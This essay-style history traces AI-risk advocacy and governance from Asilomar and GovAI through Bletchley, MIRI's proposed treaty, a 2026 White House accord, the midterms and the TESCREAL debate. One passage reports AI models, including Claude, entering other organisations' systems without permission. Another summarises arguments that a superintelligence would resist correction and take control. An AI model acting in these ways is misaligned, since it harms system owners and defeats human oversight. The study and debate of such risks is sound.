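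In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robotics which warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten the survival of the species. The version that the Parliament adopted in February 2017 still said that AI might surpass human intelligence in the long term, but left out the timeframe of a few decades and the threat to survival.

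### The Asilomar principles

FLI tried to give governments and companies a list of principles to adopt. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar in California, where the sceptical panel of AI scientists had met in 2009. The organisers collected proposals from earlier reports, and small groups revised them. A principle stayed on the list only if at least 90% of those who voted on it agreed.

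The final list had twenty-three principles. Most were about research and ethics, including one that teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The last five were about the longer term, and included strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself and developing superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals".

The high threshold for agreement encouraged cautious wording. Under the principle on catastrophic and existential risks, for instance, efforts to address them should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who thought the expected impact was close to zero could sign it and do nothing. Still, the list was harder for a sceptic to accept than FLI's 2015 open letter, because the list named existential risk and superintelligence directly.

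In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution, proposed by the Republican assemblyman Kevin Kiley, that endorsed all 23 principles as guiding values for AI and for public policy. This was a much clearer endorsement than anything in the reports from Washington and London, but it was only a statement of support and created no legal duties.

### Governance as a field of research

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who came to FHI from Yale, thought that researchers did not yet know what to ask governments to do. His programme on the governance of AI, later known as GovAI, began in 2017. In a research agenda published the following year, Dafoe divided the subject into three parts:

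- The technical landscape covers what AI may be able to do, how soon, and how well outsiders can measure progress.
- AI politics covers how countries, companies and workers will pursue their own interests, including whether they will race.
- Ideal governance covers the institutions that people would choose if they could cooperate.

Dafoe's group studied actual governments, including China's, and public opinion, whereas FHI's earlier race model had represented competing teams as numbers in a formula. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe found that 82% thought AI and robots needed careful management. About 34% thought AI able to do most human work would be harmful on balance, and 26% thought it would be beneficial. The survey is weak evidence that respondents would have supported a particular law, because people will agree to "careful management" of almost any technology.

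The group's best-known early work was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report led by FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It had 26 authors and appeared in February 2018, following a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. The report left out superintelligence and covered only what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI over the next five years, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails automatically, attacking people with drones or faking videos of politicians. Ministries already had departments for such threats, so officials could engage with the report without first accepting a theory about intelligence explosions.

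*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also asked AI researchers to consider whether some results were too dangerous to publish in full. OpenAI, which had contributed to the report, acted on this idea in February 2019, before it had led to any law. The company withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

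Another route was to set up an organisation close to government and staff it with people who knew the arguments about AI risk. In January 2019 Jason Matheny opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Matheny had worked at FHI and then run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The centre's staff wrote mainly about computer chips, skilled workers and competition with China. Officials wanted advice on these subjects, and control over advanced chips would also matter to anyone who later tried to limit powerful AI.

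GovAI left Oxford in 2021, during the faculty's freeze on FHI, and became a non-profit called the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe moved to DeepMind the same year.

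## How did AI risk become a mainstream political question?

AI risk came to the attention of heads of government in 2023, within months of the release of ChatGPT. People from the early organisations had already been advising British officials for years. After the release, they wrote some of the best-known public warnings and helped to staff the first government institute for testing advanced AI. By late 2026 an American president, a British prime minister and many American voters were concerned about AI, though often about different dangers.

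### Before ChatGPT

Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched his book *The Precipice* in March 2020. He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a one in ten chance that AI would cause one. His estimate was one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord ranked the risks by personal judgement, as Bostrom had in 2002. Bostrom had placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among sudden disasters, while Ord placed AI first.

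The pandemic made officials more willing to listen to warnings about existential risk. Sandberg writes that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on the subject, and that Britain's prime minister quoted Ord's book to the UN General Assembly. Boris Johnson gave that speech in September 2021 to demand action on climate change. Ord thought climate change a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe, so the quotation shows that Johnson or his staff knew of the book, but not that they had noticed its main warning.

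Ord also led *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a report that asked the British government for better protection against extreme risks. Its eleven authors came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to FHI's press notice, the report found that officials tended to leave such risks out of their assessments and to prepare for the previous disaster, so their pandemic plans had assumed influenza. *Future Proof* called for a chief risk officer in government, more officials who understood AI, and a commitment to keep AI out of systems that control nuclear weapons. *The world needs a chief risk officer* (Axios, 2021) recommended the report to leaders around the world.

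Three months later the government published its National AI Strategy, in which it promised to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had set superintelligence aside as less pressing than ordinary risks. "Non-aligned" was the researchers' term, so their ideas had reached whoever drafted the sentence. But the strategy committed officials to little more than coordinating an assessment of long-term risks.

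### A letter, a sentence and a summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded with an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signers called on every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a fear Samuel Butler had described in 1863.

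More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. Pranksters had added some of the first names, including China's president. No leading company announced a pause, and Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month. But the letter did get newspapers and legislatures to discuss the idea of stopping AI.

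Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5 million that year. On 30 May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it that short.

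Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. So did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI. The statement committed none of them to slowing down, which helps explain why they could agree to it. It still changed the politics, because nobody could dismiss extinction as a worry only outsiders had. Some critics suspected that the companies wanted to advertise the power of their products or shape regulation in their favour. That may be true of some signers, but it explains Hinton and Bengio poorly, since neither ran an AI company.

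Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the three company heads six days before the statement appeared. His government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On 1 and 2 November 2023, he held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and I. J. Good had broken codes during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or accidental. FLI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Open Philanthropy were among the guests.

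The declaration created no legal duties, but the summit had three practical results:

- Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced an institute of its own.
- Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.
- Bengio agreed to lead an international scientific report on AI safety.

The British institute drew some of its staff from the older network. Krueger helped the taskforce plan its research. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at FHI and co-written *Future Proof*, became the institute's chief technology officer. In 2024 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had long worked on alignment, became head of AI safety at the American institute.

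### Fellows in Washington

Critics soon asked who was paying for this expertise. In October 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). Much of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit. Lazzaro reported that three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows (*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, 2023). So did Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

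A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements. Critics complained that the fellows might steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, had funded OpenAI.

Horizon answered that government needed people who understood technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes its aim as supplying public servants with technical skills at a time when policymakers were struggling to keep up. Founders Pledge, in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, adds that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That record is a good reply to the fear that fellows would go back to industry and lobby their old offices, but it does little to address the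 charge that one funder was choosing which kind of expert Congress heard from.

Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised its *Technology Policy Fellowship*, listing congressional offices and executive agencies as possible hosts, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is too strong. But a voter who read about a senator's AI bill had no easy way to learn who paid the person advising on it.

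The fear that the fellows would displace rules for companies is hard to test, since Congress did not pass the licensing plan either. The executive branch was more receptive. Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI, was by then president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him telling staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Days later, President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Matheny had a motive to present RAND's work as influential, but he described the order before it was public.

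The connection became a political liability when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's order on his first day. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute the same week, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to shape regulation for its own benefit. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in the Examiner that it was improper for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

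### The Singularity Institute's successor asks for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed course more sharply than any other early organisation. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had told supporters to fight or evade regulation of AI. On 29 March 2023, he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He had not signed FLI's letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. He wrote that countries should track every graphics processor sold, since these chips are used to train AI, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

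By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their technical research. In 2023 they made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI their top priority. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained that GPT-4 was better than some of them had expected, and that officials and the public had reacted more sensibly than they had feared. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that year, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. In a poll of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away.

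Bourgon did not expect governments to agree to a ban soon. He proposed that they first build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment needed to shut down a dangerous project if they later decided to. A colleague disagreed in the same announcement, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning and would achieve more by persuading decision-makers at the laboratories.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

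1. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They train a large network until it performs well, and it ends up with whatever inner drives produce that performance.
2. Such drives fit the training only loosely. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none.
3. A superintelligence with slightly wrong drives would therefore want a world that has no place for people, and it would be able to get one.
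4. Nobody can practise on a superintelligence, because the first serious failure would be the last.

Several reviewers, including the philosopher William MacAskill, objected that the last two steps depend on a sudden jump in AI's ability. They argued that if AI improves gradually, developers can find and correct bad drives in weaker systems before the stakes are so high. Yudkowsky and Soares think those corrections will stop working once a system is clever enough to resist them. Results from today's models are relevant to the second step, but they can't settle this disagreement about much stronger models.

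MIRI also drafted an international agreement in 2025 to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders believe GPT-4 required, and inspectors would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

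A rough calculation shows why that last limit is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then need

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the ceiling. An unregistered cluster could not do much harm in that time unless researchers found much more efficient methods. The draft therefore restricted research on such methods too, which is harder to verify than counting chips and a much greater intrusion on science. Its authors conceded that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

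MIRI was no longer racing to build superintelligence, but it still wanted it to be built eventually. Bourgon, like Soares in 2018, thought it would be a tragedy never to develop it. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped a halt would give people time to enhance their own intelligence, perhaps by uploading, so that more capable successors could solve alignment. The 2000 plan had rejected uploading as too slow to be useful in a race.

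### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

FLI took up the idea of a ban a month after the book appeared. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports developing it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable.

| Date | Organiser | What signers asked for | Company leaders who signed | What followed |
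|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training models beyond GPT-4 | Musk, but none from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic at the top | No pause |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Governments repeated the concern; no binding limits |
| October 2025 | FLI | A ban on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | None from the leading companies | No ban |

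The 2025 signers were more politically varied than those of 2023. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people added their names. FLI had begun as a volunteer group and grew with the help of a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, which it sold for hundreds of millions of dollars.

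FLI set conditions for lifting the ban but named nobody to judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support was enough. The loose wording made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same text. To draft a law from it, they would have to choose specific terms, as MIRI did when it put numbers in its treaty.

### An accord in Washington and a compact for Manchester

By mid-2026 the Trump administration had begun to review advanced models. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary review framework, which the White House kept confidential. In September, advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the White House to publish the text.

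Then the companies' own models forced the issue. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents from their testing. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they promised:

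- monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the others.

Three of the six signatories, Greg Brockman, Musk and Amodei, had founded or worked at OpenAI. The accord has no legal force, though it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

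The accord left the details to the companies. Mascellino writes that they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves. Until the companies agree on these standards, an auditor can check whether one company's controls work but has no common standard for judging whether they are strict enough.

In Britain, the leaders of the institute that came out of the Bletchley summit wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. They warned that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend (Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Burnham had the letter published the next day. He told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies.

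The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and incidents. Independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the wrong hands. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He will host the G20 in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

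Burnham wants this agreement before he introduces a British law devoted to AI, as Business Quarter (2026) reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. A shared standard would keep companies from moving to the most lenient country, but waiting for one allows a single reluctant G20 member to delay British rules. The guardrails so far don't limit what anyone may build.

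### AI in the midterm elections

Some of the American campaign money for and against AI regulation came from the same small circle. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict rules and started with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour binding rules. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused funds, $44.4 million of it from the side that wanted more regulation.

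Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that AI interests spent $27 million on a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and that the winner, Micah Lasher, used his victory speech to rebuff both companies involved.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First did well, including Scott Wiener, who had written California's AI safety bills, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, it should have helped candidates of both parties, but the results followed party lines. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

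In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters named corruption or the cost of living, and consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, which people can oppose without having any opinion about superintelligence. Local voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, describes anger about data centres as the force that shaped key races.

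The new Congress may still make testing and approval compulsory for the most powerful AI models. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects such a bill early in 2027, though Trump would have to sign it.

### Persuasion or progress?

The dates suggest that the timing of government action depended on progress in AI. FHI and CSER made much the same case to Britain before and after ChatGPT. In 2021 it produced a sentence in a strategy, whereas the £100 million taskforce came less than five months after ChatGPT. MIRI itself credits ChatGPT's success with starting the wider discussion of extinction. Burnham gave a similar reason in 2026, saying that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The White House signed its accord after models had broken into real systems.

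Governments responded differently to the same product, so progress in AI does not explain their choices. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for a month in 2023 over privacy. China's rules that summer dealt largely with what chatbots may tell people. Britain held a summit on catastrophic risk and set up an institute to test for it. FHI, CSER and GovAI were all based there, along with DeepMind, and their staff had been briefing officials since 2014. Sunak also had other motives, including wanting to give Britain a leading part in a new industry, so the comparison at most suggests that these organisations influenced British policy.

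The organisations' influence is most visible where officials needed a definition, a test or someone to hire. They had the least influence in elections, where electricity bills and building sites mattered more than Bostrom's arguments. Burnham's first guardrail begins "AI does what we want". FLI's 2015 open letter had asked for the same thing in nearly the same words. The phrase is too ordinary to prove that anyone copied it, but the British government now asks other countries to agree on the problem that the letter asked researchers to study.

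## Is concern about AI risk a continuation of transhumanism?

Concern about AI risk is partly a continuation of transhumanism. Several of the people who made AI risk a subject of research were transhumanists, and some of their values still influence how researchers define the danger. There is much less evidence that the warnings are a cover for building the technology, and the history cannot show whether AI is dangerous.

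Critics and defenders often talk past each other because the charge combines four claims:

- Shared people: the same individuals built the transhumanist movement and the AI risk organisations.
- Shared values: the organisations judge the future by transhumanist standards.
- A hidden purpose: people who warn about AI are really trying to get transhumanist technology built.
- Falsity: AI risk is imaginary or greatly exaggerated, because of where the idea came from.

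Hardly anyone disputes the claim about people, and the archives of the Extropians mailing list and the institutes' staff lists are enough to confirm it. The other three claims need different evidence.

### Three waves of research

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) gives the most careful account of how values changed. It divides research on existential risk into three waves.

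| Wave | Starting point | Why a catastrophe would be bad | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | Bostrom's 2002 paper | Humanity would never reach its posthuman potential | Trace each cause to its disaster, then look for ways to block it |
| Longtermist | Effective altruism, after 2009 | The future would lose most of its possible value | Estimate probabilities and expected value, and favour important, neglected and solvable problems |
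| Systems | The mid-2010s | Researchers disagree, and many care most about harm to living people | Study how weaknesses in society, nature and technology combine |

Effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism, but they kept its interest in enormous future populations. Researchers in the systems wave often dropped that interest too. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population campaigner, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline. AI fits that description. Her "unsexy" risks include soil erosion and shortages of fresh water, which build up slowly and result from ordinary behaviour. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge asked which vital systems a threat would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to stop it.

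Beard and Torres warn that the waves overlap, that people moved between them, and that later waves did not replace earlier ones. Around 2020, effective altruists with longtermist views still made up a large part of the field, perhaps most of it.

They wrongly date the Singularity Institute to 2005, three years after Bostrom's paper, which makes it look like a product of the new field. Yudkowsky and his co-founders opened it in 2000 to speed up AI. The scheme also has no obvious place for the experimental safety research that Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed in 2016, because a researcher can work on preventing a cleaning robot from cheating at its task without holding any view about posthumans.

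### The TESCREAL argument

Torres reached a harsher conclusion with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI systems. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, in its modern form, adds plans to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Gebru and Torres published their argument in 2024, and Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In outline, it runs as follows:

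1. Francis Galton and later eugenicists wanted to improve the human species by controlling who had children.
2. Some twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which aims to surpass humanity instead of only improving it.
3. Genetic engineering and other technologies later promised to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics, and they count modern transhumanism as an example.
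4. The other six ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism. They share members, a belief that technology will bring either paradise or apocalypse, and a preoccupation with intelligence.
5. Rich and powerful people who hold such views have driven the race to build AGI, because they expect it to deliver the paradise.
6. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, since nobody can list what it should and should not do. The race therefore produces unsafe products, and marginalised groups suffer most from them.
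7. Talk of extinction lets companies pose as protectors of humanity and avoid blame for this harm. Researchers should build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead.

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports about money and projects, and histories of eugenics. Their best evidence for the second step is Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism". According to an online article from the University of Fribourg, he kept promoting eugenics after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

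The path from Huxley to the AI risk organisations is less direct. Max More drew mainly on other thinkers when he founded Extropianism, so he may have taken little from Huxley beyond the word "transhumanism". Most modern transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas the worst eugenic programmes sterilised people by force. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion with Gebru, Torres acknowledges this difference but argues that a programme based on free choice would end up restricting freedom in practice. That is a prediction about how societies would use enhancement, and the careers of earlier eugenicists are only weak evidence for it.

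Gebru and Torres also find the old prejudices among people today. They cite offensive statements by well-known figures, approving references to Charles Murray, a political scientist whose writing on race and intelligence they consider racist, and a general fascination with IQ. Bostrom's 1996 email is evidence of this kind. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, such attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. The examples show that some influential people held these views, but showing that the views are widespread, or more common than among other engineers and philosophers, would require a survey of both groups.

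The fifth step of the argument is a claim about causes, and it has a strong rival explanation. Torres's later reference article, *TESCREAL*, presents the ideologies as the root cause of the AGI race. But the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to a "straightforwardly commercial logic" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly defines AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. The two explanations can both be right about different periods. Futurist hopes help to explain why anyone founded DeepMind in 2010, when few investors would pay for AGI research. Profit and rivalry better explain why companies with no roots in the movement joined the race later.

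The sixth step does not depend on this history. If a general-purpose system is impossible to test, it is just as unsafe whether or not Huxley influenced its makers.

Globaia notes in its digest of Gebru and Torres's paper that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideas, and that not everyone linked to an ideology holds all the views described. These qualifications make the thesis more believable but harder to test, because a researcher who denies holding any of the seven ideologies does not count against it.

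### One worldview or a quarrel?

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Brennan's main example is Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented.

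Brennan accepts that both men assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. Republicans and Democrats likewise both believe in elections, as a medieval peasant would notice. "Liberal democracy" is a useful term for what they share, but nobody can use it to predict how a politician will vote. Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as if they were one side's programme. An effective altruist can accept the arguments about AI and reject transhumanism.

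In the Truthdig discussion, Torres describes "doomers" and "accelerationists" as two schools that share the same vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody.

So the two sides largely agree about the facts and disagree about how much that difference matters. To a critic who rejects the whole vision, the difference is a dispute among people who share it. For policy it matters a great deal, since one school wants governments to shut down large training runs and the other wants them to leave AI companies alone. Readers therefore can't use a label that covers both schools to predict what a person will ask a government to do.

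### Do the risk claims depend on transhumanist values?

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer, a former scholar at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best future contains the greatest total well-being. They argue that this approach dominates the field and defines existential risk by the loss of vast future value, not by human extinction. They call it undemocratic for researchers to speak for humanity while using values that most people do not hold.

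An invented example shows when the definition makes a difference. Suppose that governments could ban superintelligence for ever.

| Outcome | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | 10% | 1% |
| People survive but never become posthuman | 30% | 79% |
| People survive and become posthuman | 60% | 20% |

If the only risk that counts is extinction, the ban cuts it from 10% to 1%. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential disaster also includes a permanent failure to reach posthumanity, and on that definition the ban raises the risk from 40% to 80%. A measure that makes AI safer without stopping it reduces the risk on either definition. Transhumanist values therefore matter most to the question of whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

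Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the ethics of extinction separately from its causes and likelihood. They also want better methods of risk assessment, a more diverse field and more democratic policy advice. A defender of the field could reply that small fields naturally attract the people who care most about them, and that other moral views dominate nearly everywhere else. That defence works for academic research, but less well once the researchers draft policy for governments, whose citizens did not choose the field's values.

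Brennan argues that the philosophy hardly enters into it. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who do not will worry more about climate change. Whether that is right depends on the size of the risk. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means

0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 million

expected deaths, without counting anyone in future generations. A person who has never heard of longtermism would have reason to act on that. If the chance is one in a billion, the same sum gives eight deaths, and only the value of future people could make the risk a global priority. Most of those who campaign about AI today think the chance is high, so their case does not need longtermism. Bostrom's claims about tiny reductions in risk do need it.

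### Is there a hidden purpose?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, goes further than the other critics. In her working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She writes that by the late 1990s, transhumanists who wanted respectability needed to escape their association with radical libertarianism. She treats Hughes's 2002 advice to stress safety and fairness as an important strategy document, and describes two ways transhumanists then presented their aims as humanitarian.

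Transhumanists sought support partly by promising to save lives. The Singularity Institute asked donors in 2002 whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, pointed out that age-related causes kill more than 100,000 people a day. Transhumanists also warned about danger. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation", meaning that a movement admits a weakness in its own project so that stronger criticism has less effect. In her account, effective altruism then drew people in with malaria nets and led the most committed of them to AI.

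As evidence, she notes that Extropians in the 1980s and 1990s and effective altruist funders in the 2020s liked many of the same projects, including prediction markets and life extension. Open Philanthropy gave more than $8.3 million to research on reversing ageing and nearly $3 million to a laboratory that maps brains, a step towards digital minds. She also mentions Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who received safety funding and later co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers.

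All this supports the claim about shared values, but the Trojan horse claim also requires concealment, and the leaders stated their hopes in public. Nate Soares of MIRI published his remark that never building AGI would be a tragedy, and Bostrom told *The Washington Post* in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Gleiberman quotes both, and relies on published texts and grant records. Letters or minutes in which leaders planned to mislead newcomers would be much better evidence. Soares put his remark in a footnote, which few donors will have read, so a milder complaint about poor disclosure is easier to defend.

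The recruitment story also fits some effective altruists better than others. Many joined through GiveWell's recommended charities, and GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky spent years advising donors not to support the Singularity Institute. Gleiberman acknowledges that effective altruists hold diverse views. She adds that many people, including her, worry about the dangers of new technology, but that Bostrom's circle worries for different reasons.

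### MIRI wants to stop AI and improve people

Gleiberman wrote in April 2023 that effective altruists thought it wrong to ban the development of superintelligence. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had received much of its money from the movement's largest funder, and it has since drafted a treaty that would impose such a ban. An organisation secretly trying to get AGI built soon would hardly spend money and risk its reputation to limit computer chips and shut down training runs.

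But MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, still hold to the older transhumanist hope. They want a halt to AI development to give people time to become clever enough, through biological enhancement or perhaps uploading, to solve alignment.

MIRI's support for raising human intelligence by technical means is the clearest case of transhumanist values surviving in an AI risk organisation. Gebru and Torres call this kind of enhancement second-wave eugenics, so they can fairly cite MIRI as a current example of the link. Since 2000 Yudkowsky has moved enhancement ahead of AI in his plans, but he still wants much of the same future.

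The proposed halt does not depend on the enhancement plan. A government could sign MIRI's treaty, refuse to fund research on enhancement and rely on ordinary scientists instead. Supporters of the halt would disagree later, over when to end it. Someone who wants people to remain as they are might never want to end it, while MIRI would consider a permanent halt a great loss.

### Transhumanists who reject the warnings

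Not all committed transhumanists share the concern about AI, which suggests that it is not simply transhumanism under another name. Max More, the founder of Extropianism, opposes the warnings and the calls to pause AI. In 2004 he proposed the "proactionary principle", which holds that people should count what they lose by restricting a technology as well as the harm it might do. Most Extropians believed something close to this in the 1990s, so on this question Yudkowsky has moved further from the movement's starting point than More has.

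Some people who reject transhumanism also worry about advanced technology. Bill Joy gave his warning in 2000 because he feared the future that transhumanists wanted. Torres is a more surprising case. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

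| | Warns that AI or other new technology could destroy humanity | Rejects such warnings about AI, or thinks they distract from present harm |
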